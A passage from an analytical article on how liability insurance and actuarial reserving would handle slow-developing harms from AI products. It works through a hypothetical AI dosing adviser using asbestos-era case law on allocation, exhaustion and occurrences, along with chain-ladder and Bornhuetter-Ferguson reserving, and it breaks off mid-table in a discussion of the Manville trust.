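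A developer should be careful about relying on *Viking Pump*. If the developer's 2028 and 2029 policies had non-cumulation clauses and a court enforced them fully, an $8 million payment from the 2027 insurer would reduce the other two limits to zero. The developer would then collect $10 million less under all sums than under pro rata. New Jersey would not allow that. In *Spaulding Composites Co. v. Aetna Cas. and Surety Co*, Long (2003) refused to let an insurer use such a clause to reduce nine years of cover to a single limit.

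Most of these cases concern policies from before 1986, when insurers using the standard American form promised to pay "all sums". They now promise to pay "those sums" to which the insurance applies. In *Thomson v. Insurance Company of North America* (2014), an Indiana appeals court treated the change as a reason to prorate, although Indiana's highest court had applied all sums to the older wording. An AI developer with a standard policy therefore starts in a weaker position than California did.

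But under the modern form, bodily injury during the policy period also includes its "continuation, change or resumption" after the period ends. The developer can argue that this makes the 2027 insurer responsible for later damage to patients first hurt in 2027. *Boston Gas* gives this argument some support, because Cordy noted that Century's policies had no clause extending cover beyond the policy period and that courts had found such clauses inconsistent with pro rata allocation. The insurer will reply that the sentence was meant to keep later policies from paying for known injuries, but the developer's reading fits the words better.

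Some insurers exclude injuries that began before the policy did. In 2025, a New Jersey trial court considered whether the insurer Arch could use such an exclusion against a claim for continuing damage. If a court enforced similar wording in the developer's 2028 and 2029 policies, only the 2027 policy could cover the early patients' injuries, so the method of allocation would hardly matter.

### Years when nobody would sell cover

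Under pro rata allocation, a company usually pays for years when it chose not to buy insurance. Courts disagree about years when it could not buy any. Some apply the unavailability rule, which leaves those years out of the calculation and so increases the share of every insured year.

New York rejected the rule in a case about two gasworks on Long Island that had polluted the ground for decades. Century had insured them from 1953 to 1969. KeySpan, which inherited the liability, argued that utilities could not buy the relevant cover before about 1925 and that insurers generally excluded gradual pollution after 1970. Stein, in *Keyspan Gas East Corporation v. Munich Reinsurance America, Inc* (2018), held that KeySpan still had to bear the share of the loss assigned to those years. If a policy pays only for damage in its own period, an insurer can't owe more because other insurers later stopped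 selling cover. Stein also objected that the rule would give a company cover for years in which it had paid no premium.

Three months later, the New Jersey Supreme Court kept the rule in a dispute over asbestos brake pads. Bendix, later part of Honeywell, had faced about 147,000 claims. It could not buy excess insurance for asbestos after 1 April 1987, but it went on making the pads until 2001. Two insurers wanted the loss divided over the years up to 2001, which would have left Honeywell to pay for the later years. The court divided it only over the years up to 1987. It stressed that every claimant in the dispute had first been exposed while Bendix was insured, and that the company had never chosen to go without cover.

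The difference can be large. Suppose a mechanic's disease developed evenly from 1977 to 1996 and the manufacturer had cover only until the end of 1986. Its insurers would pay half the loss in New York but all of it, subject to their limits, in New Jersey.

Justice Albin dissented. He thought the majority had given manufacturers a reason to keep selling a dangerous product after insurers had refused to cover it, since the earlier insurers would pay part of the bill. Bendix had exposed mechanics to asbestos for fourteen more years, and longer exposure made disease more likely and more severe. But Albin accepted the rule for a company that had stopped making the product, and wrote that its earlier insurers should stay responsible until the disease appears.

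The developer in the dosing case withdrew its adviser at the end of 2029, just as its AI cover ended. Both the majority and Albin would probably excuse it from paying for 2030 and 2031 if it could prove that it had been unable to buy cover.

A developer may find it difficult to prove that insurance was unavailable. Bendix could point to a date when a whole market closed, and the trial court still ordered evidence on the question before deciding it. AI exclusions are optional, and some specialist insurers sell cover specifically for AI. A developer that accepted an exclusion in return for a lower premium chose to keep the risk. If insurers offer only claims-made cover, a court must also decide whether that counts as available, a question that arose in a 2002 New Jersey pollution case before Judge Payne. A developer should keep every refusal its broker receives and every quote the developer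 turned down, including the price.

### Paying first and recovering later

The British courts considered a compromise in a case from Guernsey, where a gas company exposed an employee, Mr Carré, to asbestos for 27 years. He died of mesothelioma, and the company's successor, IEG, paid £250,000 in damages and interest. One insurer, whose liabilities Zurich had taken over, had covered six of the 27 years, and another had covered two.

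The UK Supreme Court held in *Zurich Insurance PLC UK Branch v International Energy Group Limited* (2015) that Zurich owed 22.08 percent of the compensation, or about £55,200, roughly in proportion to the six years it had insured the employer. Guernsey had no equivalent of the 2006 Act that makes British employers fully liable for mesothelioma, so the proportionate rule from *Barker* still applied there. But Zurich had to pay all the defence costs, because they would have been the same if the exposure had lasted only six years.

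The judges also considered what would happen in Britain, where the employer owes the victim full compensation. They held by four to three that Zurich would have to pay the full £250,000 first. It could then recover a share from the other insurer for its two years, and from IEG for the 19 years without known insurance. The minority would have made Zurich pay only its own share.

If the employer is solvent, each party ends up paying the same amount under both approaches. If the employer is insolvent, the approaches differ in who bears the loss. Lord Mance, for the majority, thought that Mr Carré could then probably have collected the full amount from Zurich, leaving Zurich with a nearly worthless claim against the employer for most of the money. Under the minority's approach, Mr Carré would have borne that loss.

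This part of the judgment did not decide the case, and it concerned a disease with unusual rules on causation. But the same method would work in the dosing case. The three insurers would first pay $24 million. They could later recover $6 million from the developer if it were solvent, reducing their share to $18 million. If the developer had collapsed, the patients would still benefit from the extra $6 million.

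### The order in which excess layers pay

Large companies often buy insurance in layers, with one or more excess policies above a primary policy. Under horizontal exhaustion, a company with several years of policies must use up the primary policies for every year before it can reach any excess policy. Under vertical exhaustion, it can reach an excess policy once it has used up the policies beneath it for the same year. Cozen O'Connor's *New York's Highest Court Creates Exception to Pro Rata Allocation* explains that the insurers in *Viking Pump* argued for horizontal exhaustion. They lost, partly because the excess policies identified the policies beneath them, all from the same period.

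California's Supreme Court also chose the vertical order for the first layer of excess cover in *Truck Insurance Exchange v. Kaiser Cement* (2024), another asbestos case. It had already done so for higher layers in 2020.

Suppose the developer of the dosing adviser had also bought a $20 million excess policy for 2028. Under all sums with stacking, it can recover the whole $30 million in either order, but different insurers pay:

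| Allocation | Primary insurers pay | 2028 excess insurer pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sums, vertical, starting with 2028 | $10m | $20m | Nothing |
| All sums, horizontal | $24m | $6m | Nothing |
| Pro rata by time | $18m | Nothing | $12m |

Under pro rata by time, the excess policy pays nothing here, because 2028's share of the loss is only $6 million and the primary policy can cover it. A developer that buys one large excess policy for the year of a major product launch may find that it pays nothing toward a slow injury. Under New Jersey's method, if the expert valued each uninsured year at $8 million, 2028's share would rise to $14 million and the excess insurer would pay $6 million of that.

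The order matters more when a primary insurer has failed. Under horizontal exhaustion, the developer may have to make up the missing $8 million itself before the excess insurer pays anything. Vertical exhaustion lets the developer start with a year whose primary insurer is solvent.

### One occurrence or many?

Policies often set a limit and a deductible for each occurrence, so the number of occurrences can change the payment more than the allocation method does. Suppose the $30 million loss consists of $150,000 for each of 200 patients. The developer claims all of it under one policy, which has an $8 million limit for each occurrence and, unlike the policies in the dosing case, no overall annual limit.

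| Deductible for each occurrence | The policy pays if there is one occurrence | The policy pays if there are 200 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $8m | $28m |
| $100,000 | $8m | $10m |
| $150,000 | $8m | Nothing |

A developer will therefore argue for many occurrences if its deductible is small and for a single occurrence if its deductible is large. Most modern policies also have an annual limit on all claims combined. If that limit were also $8 million, counting 200 occurrences could only hurt the developer.

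American courts usually count occurrences by cause rather than by victim, but they disagree about what the cause is. A court may treat a manufacturer's decision to sell a dangerous product as one cause of every injury. New York's highest court rejected that approach in *Appalachian Insurance v. General Electric* (2007), where people had breathed asbestos from insulation on General Electric turbines. They had worked at different places and times, so the court counted each person's exposure as a separate occurrence. General Electric had wanted a single occurrence because only a combined claim was large enough to reach its excess insurance.

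A faulty model looks more like a single cause than turbines at thousands of sites do, because every hospital receives advice from the same weights. An insurer could still argue that each patient received a different dose from a different doctor. If the adviser had one fault before the January 2029 modification and a different one after it, a court might well find two occurrences.

A company may also owe several deductibles when a loss spans several policy years. In New Jersey, it must pay the full deductible for every triggered year, even though each insurer pays only a share of the loss, according to FindLaw's *New Jersey’s Appellate Division Rejects Proration of Insurance Policy Deductibles*. Massachusetts prorates the company's retention, the part of a loss it agrees to bear before the insurer pays, unless the policy clearly says otherwise. If each of the developer's three policies had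 a $1 million retention, the developer would bear $3 million under New Jersey's rule. In Massachusetts, it would bear only a fifth of each retention because the injury lasted five years, for a total of $600,000.

### Payments in the dosing case

With the original three policies and no deductibles, the $30 million loss could be divided in at least six ways:

| Trigger and allocation | 2027 insurer | 2028 insurer | 2029 insurer | All insurers | Developer |
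|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous trigger, pro rata by time | $6m | $6m | $6m | $18m | $12m |
| Continuous trigger, all sums with stacking | $8m | $8m | $8m | $24m | $6m |
| Continuous trigger, all sums without stacking | $8m | Nothing | Nothing | $8m | $22m |
| Continuous trigger, pro rata by time, with 2030 and 2031 left out as unavailable | $8m | $8m | $8m | $24m | $6m |
| Injury in fact from 2028, pro rata by time | Nothing | $7.5m | $7.5m | $15m | $15m |
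| Manifestation in 2031 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | $30m |

Without stacking, the developer could choose any of the three policies, and the insurer it chose could ask the other two to contribute. When the court leaves 2030 and 2031 out of the pro rata division, each insured year's share rises to $10 million, but the policy limit caps each payment at $8 million. The total is the same as under all sums with stacking. If the loss were $5 million, the insurers would pay all of it under either rule, but only $3 million under ordinary pro rata.

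The developer bought only $24 million of cover, so it would bear at least $6 million of the loss even under the most favorable rule. It could have avoided this shortfall by buying higher limits in 2027, when AI cover was easy to get.

### Who should bear the years without AI cover?

The wording of the old policies does not settle how to divide the loss. Judges in California and Massachusetts read much the same phrases and reached opposite results, each side confident that the language was plain. The New Jersey Supreme Court said that the phrase "all sums" was never designed to divide a continuing injury. One of the standard policy's drafters had explained that it contained no formula because nobody could devise one that was fair in every situation. Insurers selling AI cover now have forty years of litigation to learn from, so they have no similar excuse for leaving the method out. If they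 want pro rata allocation, they can write it into the policy.

All sums is better for victims. If a patient has a $150,000 claim, three insurers owe $30,000 each under pro rata and the last $60,000 depends on the developer, while under all sums one insurer owes the whole amount. United Policyholders' *Keyspan East Gast Corporation v. Munich Re America, Inc* (2018), a brief from a group that supports policyholders, argues that all sums also spares the company from suing every insurer. Cordy had objected in *Boston Gas*, nine years earlier, that all sums only delays the litigation, because the insurer that pays will sue the others. That is true, but the patient may have been paid before the insurers sue each other.

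The arguments for pro rata are that it encourages companies to buy insurance and is fairer to an insurer that covered a single year. The Massachusetts court objected that all sums treats a company that insured itself once like a company that did so for decades. The objection is right for small losses but overstated for large ones. With $8 million limits and stacking, a developer that bought one policy would recover $8 million of its $30 million loss, while one that bought three would recover $24 million. The New Jersey court also admitted that it could not be sure its pro rata rule would persuade companies to buy more insurance.

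A developer that could have bought AI cover and chose not to should pay for the uninsured years. It is harder to decide who should pay when the developer tried to buy cover and couldn't. *KeySpan* is persuasive as a reading of the contract, because the 2029 insurer never agreed to cover 2031. But that insurer accepted a premium to cover slow injuries from a product then in use, and it could foresee that some of the damage would continue. Making the developer pay for the later years would not have prevented any of the overdoses, because they had already ended by then.

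The answer should change if the developer keeps selling. A developer that runs its model in the cloud can usually end all further exposure in a day, whereas a brake manufacturer that stops production can't retrieve the pads already in people's cars. If the developer keeps the service running after insurers have refused to cover it, Albin's argument applies more strongly to it than to Bendix, and the developer should bear the cost of the later damage.

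A developer that has withdrawn its product can sometimes still reduce the harm. If it learns in 2030 that its doses were too high, a prompt warning to hospitals could lead to earlier diagnoses and smaller losses. A court could reasonably leave out only the uninsured years before the developer knew enough to give that warning. The insurers should still pay the patients first, as the majority suggested in *Zurich*, and recover the developer's share afterwards.

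## Setting money aside for claims not yet made

The $30 million loss in the dosing case covers only the patients whom doctors had diagnosed by December 2031. Other patients took the same doses, and some of them have kidney damage that nobody has found. The developer and its insurers have to estimate what those patients will cost before any of them files a claim.

An insurer's reserves are its estimate of what it still has to pay on policies it has already sold. Part of the money is for claims it knows about, and another part is for IBNR ("incurred but not reported"), the estimated cost of harms that have happened but have not yet led to a claim. If an insurer expects to pay a total of $10 million on its 2028 policies, has paid $3 million and holds $4 million for known claims, its IBNR is the remaining $3 million.

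IBNR can make up most of the reserve on an old occurrence policy. A claims-made insurer needs much less, because it rarely owes anything for claims that arrive after the reporting period ends. A dormant fault adds nothing to IBNR until it hurts someone. An insurer worried about such faults has to price them into the policies that will be in force when the harm occurs.

### Projecting from past claims

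The chain-ladder method assumes that claims from recent years will arrive at the same pace as claims from earlier years. Suppose an insurer covers injuries caused by delivery robots. This table shows its claims at the end of 2029, with the actuary's projections marked by an asterisk.

| Year of injury | Claims by the end of that year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40 | 60 | 66 |
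| 2028 | 60 | 90 | 99* |
| 2029 | 80 | 120* | 132* |

For 2027 and 2028 together, claims grew from 100 to 150 in the first year after the injuries, a factor of 1.5. In the following year, the 2027 claims grew from 60 to 66, a factor of 1.1. The actuary multiplies the 90 claims for 2028 by 1.1 to get 99, and the 80 claims for 2029 by both factors to get 132. The insurer should therefore expect 61 more claims, 9 from 2028 and 52 from 2029. The actuary can add another factor for claims that arrive later than that, but the table contains no evidence of its size.

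The method works well for robots that knock people over, because the victims know at once that they are hurt. It is less reliable for a recent year, because each early claim has a large effect on the projected total. Five more claims at the end of 2029 would have raised the projection for that year by about eight.

Ronald Bornhuetter and Ronald Ferguson, two American actuaries, published a steadier method in 1972. The actuary starts with a prior estimate of the total, usually based on premiums or on similar products, and uses the reporting pattern only to work out how much of that total is still to come:

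*Unreported claims = prior estimate × share not yet reported*

In the robot example, insurers normally receive about 61 percent of claims by the end of the year of injury (1 divided by 1.65). If the prior estimate for 2029 was 110 claims, the actuary expects 39 percent of them, or about 43, to arrive later. Adding the 80 known claims gives 123, compared with 132 under the chain ladder. An unusual first year affects this result less than it affects the chain ladder's, but the result depends on the prior estimate.

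### Why both methods failed for asbestos

An insurer that looked back in 1970 at the policies it had sold to an asbestos manufacturer in 1950 might have found no asbestos claims at all. The chain ladder estimates total claims by multiplying the claims received so far by a factor, so its estimate would also have been zero.

The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method would hardly have helped. The underwriters of 1950 had not allowed for an epidemic of lung disease, so the prior estimate would have left it out. The usual reporting pattern for liability claims would also have implied that almost all claims had already been reported. With a prior estimate of $10 million and 99 percent of claims assumed reported, the method gives an IBNR of $100,000.

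The opposite error became possible once workers began to sue. Claims on policies from the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s arrived at about the same time because lawyers and courts had changed, not because the policies had reached the same age. If claims on one policy year jump from 2 to 40 in twelve months, the chain ladder produces a factor of 20, which would greatly overestimate claims if applied to newer policies.

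S&P Global (2026) connects many of the large reserve shortfalls of the early 2000s with latent liabilities such as asbestos and pollution. But long latency isn't the only reason reserves fall short. According to Risk & Insurance's *Liability Insurers Face Unexpected Reserve Headwinds in Recent Years* (2026), American insurers had to add $7.30 billion in 2025 to earlier estimates for their main class of occurrence liability business, and much of that shortfall came from policies only a few years old.

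### Starting with the people exposed

Actuaries replaced these methods for asbestos with exposure models, which begin with the number of people who breathed the dust and use epidemiology to predict how many will fall ill. In 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency used this formula for the yearly risk of mesothelioma:

*Risk = K × f × [(t − 10)³ − (t − 10 − d)³]*

Here *t* is the number of years since first exposure, *d* is the length of the exposure in years, *f* is the concentration of fibres in the air and *K* is a constant for how dangerous the fibres are. The formula applies once *t* is greater than *d* plus ten. For someone exposed for five years, the part in square brackets is 875 after twenty years and 11,375 after forty. The yearly risk is therefore thirteen times as high at forty years as at twenty, which explains why an insurer could learn little from the first two decades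 of claims.

The actuary then multiplies the predicted number of patients by the share likely to sue and by the average cost of a claim, including legal defence. To work out what one insurer would owe, the actuary must also estimate the manufacturer's share of each claim and apply the trigger and allocation rules to the policies.

The medical part of these models predicted mesothelioma deaths well, according to RAND's comparison of forecast and actual deaths. The weak part was the estimate of what share of people would sue. If an actuary assumes that 30 percent will claim and 60 percent do, the cost is double the forecast even if the medical prediction is perfect.

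### How long the money will last

A simpler check is the survival ratio:

*Survival ratio = reserves ÷ average yearly payments*

American insurers held $12.37 billion in net asbestos reserves at the end of 2024, according to S&P figures in Risk & Insurance's *P&C Insurers Face Mounting Asbestos Claims Despite Shrinking Reserves* (2025). PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reports that they paid $1.46 billion in 2023 and $1.49 billion in 2024. At the average annual rate for those two years, the reserves would last about 8.4 years, a figure known as the survival ratio.

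AM Best's figures are higher but give much the same result. *Best's Special Report* (December 2025) puts asbestos reserves at $14.5 billion, and Risk & Insurance's *A&E Reserves Continue Steady Decline* (2025) reports payments of $1.8 billion for 2024, so the reserves would cover about eight years of payments at that rate.

A ratio of eight means that the money would last eight years at the current rate of payment, but claims may continue after that. The ratio can also look healthier just because an insurer has slowed its payments. For AI, the ratio is useless at first because a developer that has never paid a claim would be dividing by zero.

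Insurers have kept adding to their asbestos reserves, though by less than they pay out. In 2024 they recognised $1.5 billion in new asbestos losses, 37.3 percent more than the year before and the most in five years, according to AM Best. Travelers, one of the largest insurers involved, recognised $242 million in 2024 and added $277 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Risk & Insurance. Insurance Insider's *Travelers hit by $224mn asbestos deterioration* reports that the company added $224 million in an earlier year after raising its forecast of the cost of settling and defending mesothelioma claims.

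AM Best estimates that insurers' asbestos losses will ultimately total $100 billion, and calculates that insurers have already paid or reserved all but about $3 billion of that. If they kept recognising $1.5 billion in losses a year, they would reach the estimate around the end of 2026.

Exposure models are far better than the chain ladder for asbestos, but they have not produced a stable estimate. In December 2012, AM Best raised its estimate of US asbestos losses to $85 billion and saw "no end to these losses in sight", according to Claims Journal's *A.M. Best Raises U.S. Asbestos Losses Estimate to $85B* (2012). Insurance Insider's *AM Best* puts the increase at $10 billion. By November 2016, insurers had paid or reserved nearly all of the $85 billion and were still recognising about $2.1 billion in losses a year, Insurance Journal (2016) reported. AM Best raised its estimate to $100 billion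 that month, and Insurance Insider's *Asbestos loss outlook rises to $100bn for US carriers* gives changing litigation and longer lives as the reasons.

### Lloyd's and Equitas

Low reserves did the most harm to people who had nothing to do with the original policies. Lloyd's of London is an insurance market, and for most of its history its backers were private individuals called Names, who pledged everything they owned. Each group of Names normally closed its accounts two years after its year of trading by paying a later group to take over any remaining claims. The price depended on an estimate of IBNR. These estimates left out most of the coming asbestos claims, so people who joined in the 1980s were paid far too little to take on losses from policies written decades earlier.

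Some Names accused Lloyd's of fraud. The English Court of Appeal rejected that claim in *Society of Lloyd's v Jaffray* (2002) but found that Lloyd's brochures had wrongly implied that a rigorous audit system produced reasonable estimates of unknown losses.

In 1996, Lloyd's moved its non-life liabilities from 1992 and earlier into a new company, Equitas, according to Crowell & Moring's *Names no longer need Nytol to sleep easy*. Some of the policies dated from the early 1900s. PropertyCasualty360's *Equitas transaction a winner for all parties* (2006) reports that a decade later, asbestos still accounted for about 55 percent of Equitas's reserves, and 34,000 Names, many of them elderly, had a stake in whether the money would last.

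National Indemnity, part of Berkshire Hathaway, agreed in 2006 to take over the risk. Equitas had reserves of $8.7 billion that March. Insurance Journal (2006) reports that National Indemnity first offered $5.7 billion of cover above that, with up to $7 billion available in all. The claims could therefore cost about two thirds more than Equitas expected before the first part of the cover ran out.

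In return, National Indemnity received almost all of Equitas's assets, which Business Insurance's *Berkshire Hathaway completes Equitas deal* (2007) valued at £4.9 billion. Lloyd's contributed another £72 million, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Berkshire to reinsure 7b of Equitas* (2006). National Indemnity could invest the money until claims fell due. According to Equitas, the High Court approved the legal transfer of the old policies on 25 June 2009. Lloyd's had written the last of them more than sixteen years earlier.

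A large AI developer could make a similar deal and pay a specialist to take over its old liabilities. But the buyer took on the Lloyd's claims because Equitas had billions of pounds to hand over. A start-up that has set nothing aside can't offer anyone enough to accept an open-ended liability.

### What the AI incident data can show

The best available data on AI reporting delays come from Allmendinger and colleagues. Databases had listed about a quarter of the incidents within 5 days of the start of the harm, half within 117 days, and three quarters within 485 days.

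An actuary could treat that 75 percent as a reporting pattern. Suppose, as an invented example, that a group of harms all began 485 days ago and 30 of them are now in the databases. The chain ladder gives 30 ÷ 0.75, or 40 harms in all, so 10 are unreported. If the actuary's prior estimate was 50 harms, Bornhuetter-Ferguson gives 50 × 0.25, or 12.5 unreported harms, and 42.5 in all.

The two answers are close together and may both be far too low, because researchers can measure the delay only for incidents that someone has already found. Suppose an older group contained 100 harms. People found 30 within 485 days and another 10 before the researchers collected their data, but nobody will find the other 60 for years. The researchers would see only 40 incidents and calculate that 75 percent were found within 485 days, when the true share is 30 percent.

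| Assumptions for a group with 30 reports | Unreported | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chain ladder, 75 percent reported | 10 | 40 |
| Bornhuetter-Ferguson, prior of 50, 75 percent reported | 12.5 | 42.5 |
| Bornhuetter-Ferguson, prior of 100, 75 percent reported | 25 | 55 |
| Either method, 30 percent reported (with a prior of 100) | 70 | 100 |

Even an actuary who correctly guesses that there are 100 harms gets only 55 if they assume the wrong reporting pattern. The problem is worse for generative AI because it is so new. The data end in September 2026, so any recorded harm from a product released after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 must have surfaced less than four years after release. The data can't show ten-year delays for these products, however common such delays turn out to be.

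The delay measurements have other weaknesses. Allmendinger and colleagues knew when the harm began for only 4,276 of 9,001 incidents. When they knew only the month or year, they used its first day, which makes some delays look longer than they were. The databases also rely on press coverage, so they miss incidents that no journalist reports, and companies rarely disclose these incidents in their securities filings.

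Database records also don't match legal claims one to one. The researchers count an ongoing episode and any lawsuits that follow as a single incident, so one record may represent thousands of claimants. Another may lead to no claim because there is no obvious company to sue. Malicious use accounted for 3,828 of the incidents, and in 1,706 of those the researchers found no named organisation that had supplied or deployed the system. Insurers also need to know when people will claim, which may be years after a newspaper reports the harm.

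An actuary could still use the figures to estimate how long the press takes to notice conspicuous failures. For kidney damage or the effects of a companion chatbot, the figures give at best a minimum for that delay.

### One fault, many claims

Reserving also depends on customers' losses being largely independent of one another. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million to an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer should expect to pay about $10 million and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the businesses use the same model and a single fault would hurt every one of them, the expected cost is still $10 million. But the insurer now has a 99 percent chance of paying nothing and a 1 percent chance of paying $1 billion, so a $10 million reserve will be either unneeded or far too small.

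Howden Re's *AI liability in casualty*, a discussion among specialists at a reinsurance broker, warns that the failure of one widely used model could lead to claims across industries and kinds of policy. The same loss might count as product liability, professional negligence or a cyber incident. Three reserving teams at one insurer could each leave it out, assuming that another team has included it.

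When a shared fault becomes public, it also distorts the reporting pattern. In the robot example, 60 claims by the end of the year of injury normally lead to 99 in total. If publicity about a fault prompts all 99 victims to claim in the first year, the chain ladder multiplies 99 by 1.65 and predicts 163. A careful actuary would check whether more people had been injured or victims were just claiming sooner.

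Changes in the law can affect every past year at once. The Geneva Association says long-tail liability is hard to predict partly because legal, technological and social conditions change. The EU's new product liability rules, for example, make old reporting patterns for software a poor guide to European claims over products released after 8 December 2026. Josh Everdell of Howden Re points out that insurers must decide on AI cover long before courts establish consistent precedents.

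Hemenway (2026), in *Chubb CEO Greenberg*, reports that Evan Greenberg, chief executive of the insurer Chubb, is more confident and believes the industry can handle AI liability with the approach it has used for earlier emerging risks. Insurers survived asbestos, and they can limit how much they sell to customers who depend on the same model. But according to Risk & Insurance, Chubb's group was among about a dozen large insurers behind the rise in asbestos losses in 2024. Past experience may help an insurer stay solvent without enabling it to set an accurate reserve.

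### When a developer has to record the liability

Insurers have to include losses incurred but not reported (IBNR) in their accounts. An AI developer follows the general rules for uncertain losses, which often let it wait longer to record a liability. Under American rules, a company records a liability when a loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. The international standard, IAS 37, requires a present obligation from a past event, a payment that is more likely than not, and a reliable estimate. Accountants usually read "probable" in the American rules as a higher threshold than "more likely than not."

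The developer can set money aside before anyone sues. But if no potential claimant has shown awareness of a claim, American accounting rules don't require even a note in the accounts unless the developer thinks that someone will probably make a claim and that the claim has a reasonable chance of succeeding.

The two systems can also produce different figures from the same estimate. Suppose the developer expects later dosing claims to cost between $10 million and $50 million and considers every amount in that range equally likely. It would record the minimum, $10 million, under American rules and the midpoint, $30 million, under IAS 37. IAS 37 is also stricter about insurance, because the company can count an insurer's payment as an asset only when the payment is virtually certain. A dispute over whether flawed advice was an accident would probably prevent the company from counting the payment.

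Asbestos companies often estimated only the next few years of claims, arguing that later claims were too uncertain to estimate. For its Bendix brake pads, Honeywell counted only five years of future claims from people who had not yet sued. In 2018, after questions from the staff of the US securities regulator, it extended the estimate to cover all expected future claims, which raised its recorded liability by more than $1 billion.

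Accounting rules therefore give a developer a reason not to test its old models, because without tests it may be able to say honestly that it can't estimate a loss. If tests in 2030 show that the dosing adviser recommended doses that were too high, its developer will probably have to start estimating the loss, even though no patient has complained. Auditors could weaken this incentive by asking whether the company still has its old models and what it has done to check them.

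### Reserving by model version

An actuary with little claims history can borrow the structure of the asbestos exposure models. The developer needs a record for each version of its system, showing when it was in use, which deployers used it, how many people were affected and any known errors. Most of this is counts and dates, so a developer can keep it for decades without storing patients' files. Hospitals can keep the prescribing records that identify individuals.

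Suppose that in early 2032 the developer of the dosing adviser and the hospitals run the old prescriptions through corrected software and find 1,000 patients who received excessive doses. Doctors test a random sample from each version and use the results to estimate how many of the patients have kidney damage:

| Version | Patients overdosed | Estimated injured | Already diagnosed | Not yet diagnosed |
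|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2027 and 2028 | 600 | 300 | 170 | 130 |
| Modified, 2029 | 400 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 200 |

The $30 million loss comes from the 200 patients already diagnosed, at $150,000 each. Nobody knows how many of the other 200 will claim, and the asbestos forecasts got that number wrong, so the actuary should use several scenarios instead of a single figure.

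| Share of the remaining patients who claim | Claims | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 50 | $7.5m |
| 50 percent | 100 | $15m |
| 90 percent | 180 | $27m |

If the actuary gives these scenarios chances of 30, 50 and 20 percent, the expected cost is $15.15 million. That is a sensible reserve, but the developer also needs enough capital to survive the $27 million outcome. Other scenarios could include a change in the law, or much higher costs if some patients need transplants. A letter to all 1,000 patients would probably raise the share who claim, but it could lower the cost of each claim by getting people treated earlier.

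Insurers should keep similar records across their customers, grouped by underlying model. An insurer could then add up what one fault in a popular model would cost it and refuse new business that would take the total above a limit it has set. Customers may not know which model their software uses, so the insurer will have to ask for this information when it sells the policy.

The method is much weaker for companion chatbots. A developer may know how many hours each person spent talking to each version, but nobody has a formula that turns those hours into a probability of illness, as the mesothelioma formula does with fibre exposure. Until researchers have followed users long enough to produce one, an honest estimate of chatbot injuries in 2040, for example, will be a wide range.

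In the dosing case, if the three insurers have paid their full $24 million to the first 200 patients, they owe nothing to the next 200. In the middle scenario, the developer would then have to pay the whole $15 million itself, on top of the $6 million it already owes. When a company can't pay, bankruptcy courts also have to estimate future claims, because whatever today's claimants receive is no longer available to patients who fall ill later.

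## Paying victims after the responsible company has gone

A company that is profitable today can be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what it owes, by the time its victims sue. Suppose a developer earns $10 million a year from 2027 to 2031, pays all of it to shareholders and closes. If victims file $50 million of claims in 2034, the shareholders will usually keep their $50 million and the victims will get nothing.

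Creditors can undo some payments to shareholders, mainly those that a company made when it was already insolvent or that left it with too little capital. In most American states they have about four years to do so. Delaware, where many start-ups incorporate, lets people sue a company for three years after it dissolves. A company that wants stronger protection for its shareholders can ask a court to approve a reserve for unknown claims likely to arise within five years, or up to ten if the court extends the period, but most asbestos disease takes longer than that to appear.

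Old insurance can outlast the company. Under ordinary American liability policies, the policyholder's bankruptcy does not release the insurer. In *Krafft-Murphy* (2013), a plastering contractor that had dissolved in 1999 still faced asbestos suits more than ten years later. Delaware's Supreme Court held that unused liability policies could count as the company's property, so a judge could appoint a receiver to deal with the suits. A developer with only claims-made policies leaves no comparable coverage once the reporting periods have ended.

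### Would compulsory insurance help?

A law requiring developers to buy insurance would provide money to pay claims against them and might also make them more careful. Trout examines the second possibility. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance and could gain from a mandate, although it did not fund the research. Critics of the idea point to insurers that charged too little to win customers, or that helped policyholders avoid liability by complying superficially and hiding information.

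Long delays make this kind of failure more likely. An insurer that underprices slow injuries can look profitable for a decade, and the managers responsible may have left before the claims arrive. If the developer buys claims-made cover, which pays only for claims made during the policy period, one insurer may pay for a thorough inspection in 2028 while the savings go to whichever company insures the developer in 2034.

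Trout proposes that lawmakers require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through one specialist insurer that the developers own together. Lawmakers would also bar pure captives, each of which is owned by the one company it insures.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a model taken from nuclear power. It argues that developers alone should be liable for catastrophic losses from AI, without proof of fault, up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves. Insurers would have few past losses to learn from, so they would have to study how a disaster might happen and inspect the developers, as nuclear insurers do with reactors.

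The main objections to insurance are that nobody can price the risk, that the insurance lobby could distort the rules, and that governments might rely on insurance instead of regulating. The 2024 paper accepts that insurance can't fully replace regulation. The pricing objection is harder to answer for slow harm, because actuaries still have no formula for estimating the risk of chatbot injuries, whereas engineers can trace how a reactor might overheat.

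The mandate would also miss many victims of companies that have closed. It concentrates on catastrophes because Trout finds that insurers can add much less where customers and markets already punish a bad product. A $30 million loss from a dosing adviser would probably fall outside it. To cover such losses, lawmakers would need to broaden the mandate and require occurrence cover or a long tail. Otherwise the insurance could end when the developer closed.

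### The Manville trust

Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It was solvent by ordinary measures but faced about 16,000 lawsuits, and it expected many more from people who were not yet ill. Those people could not file claims or vote on the company's reorganization plan, so the court appointed a lawyer to represent them.

The plan took effect in 1988 and put cash, insurance money and a large shareholding in the reorganised company into a trust. Asbestos victims could no longer sue the company and had to claim from the trust.

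The trust at first paid settled claims in full, but by 1990 it had almost run out of cash. After a long restructuring, it paid 10 percent of each claim's value from 1995 and 5 percent from 2001. A worker with a $200,000 claim might have been promised the whole sum in 1989, while an equally sick worker in 2002 would have received $10,000.

An invented example shows the choice the trustees faced. A bankrupt developer has $30 million. It owes $20 million to people who are already ill, and an actuary expects another $80 million in later claims.

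| Method | Present claimants receive | Later claimants receive |
|---|---|---|
| Pay present claims in full | $20m (100 percent) | $10m (12.5 percent) |
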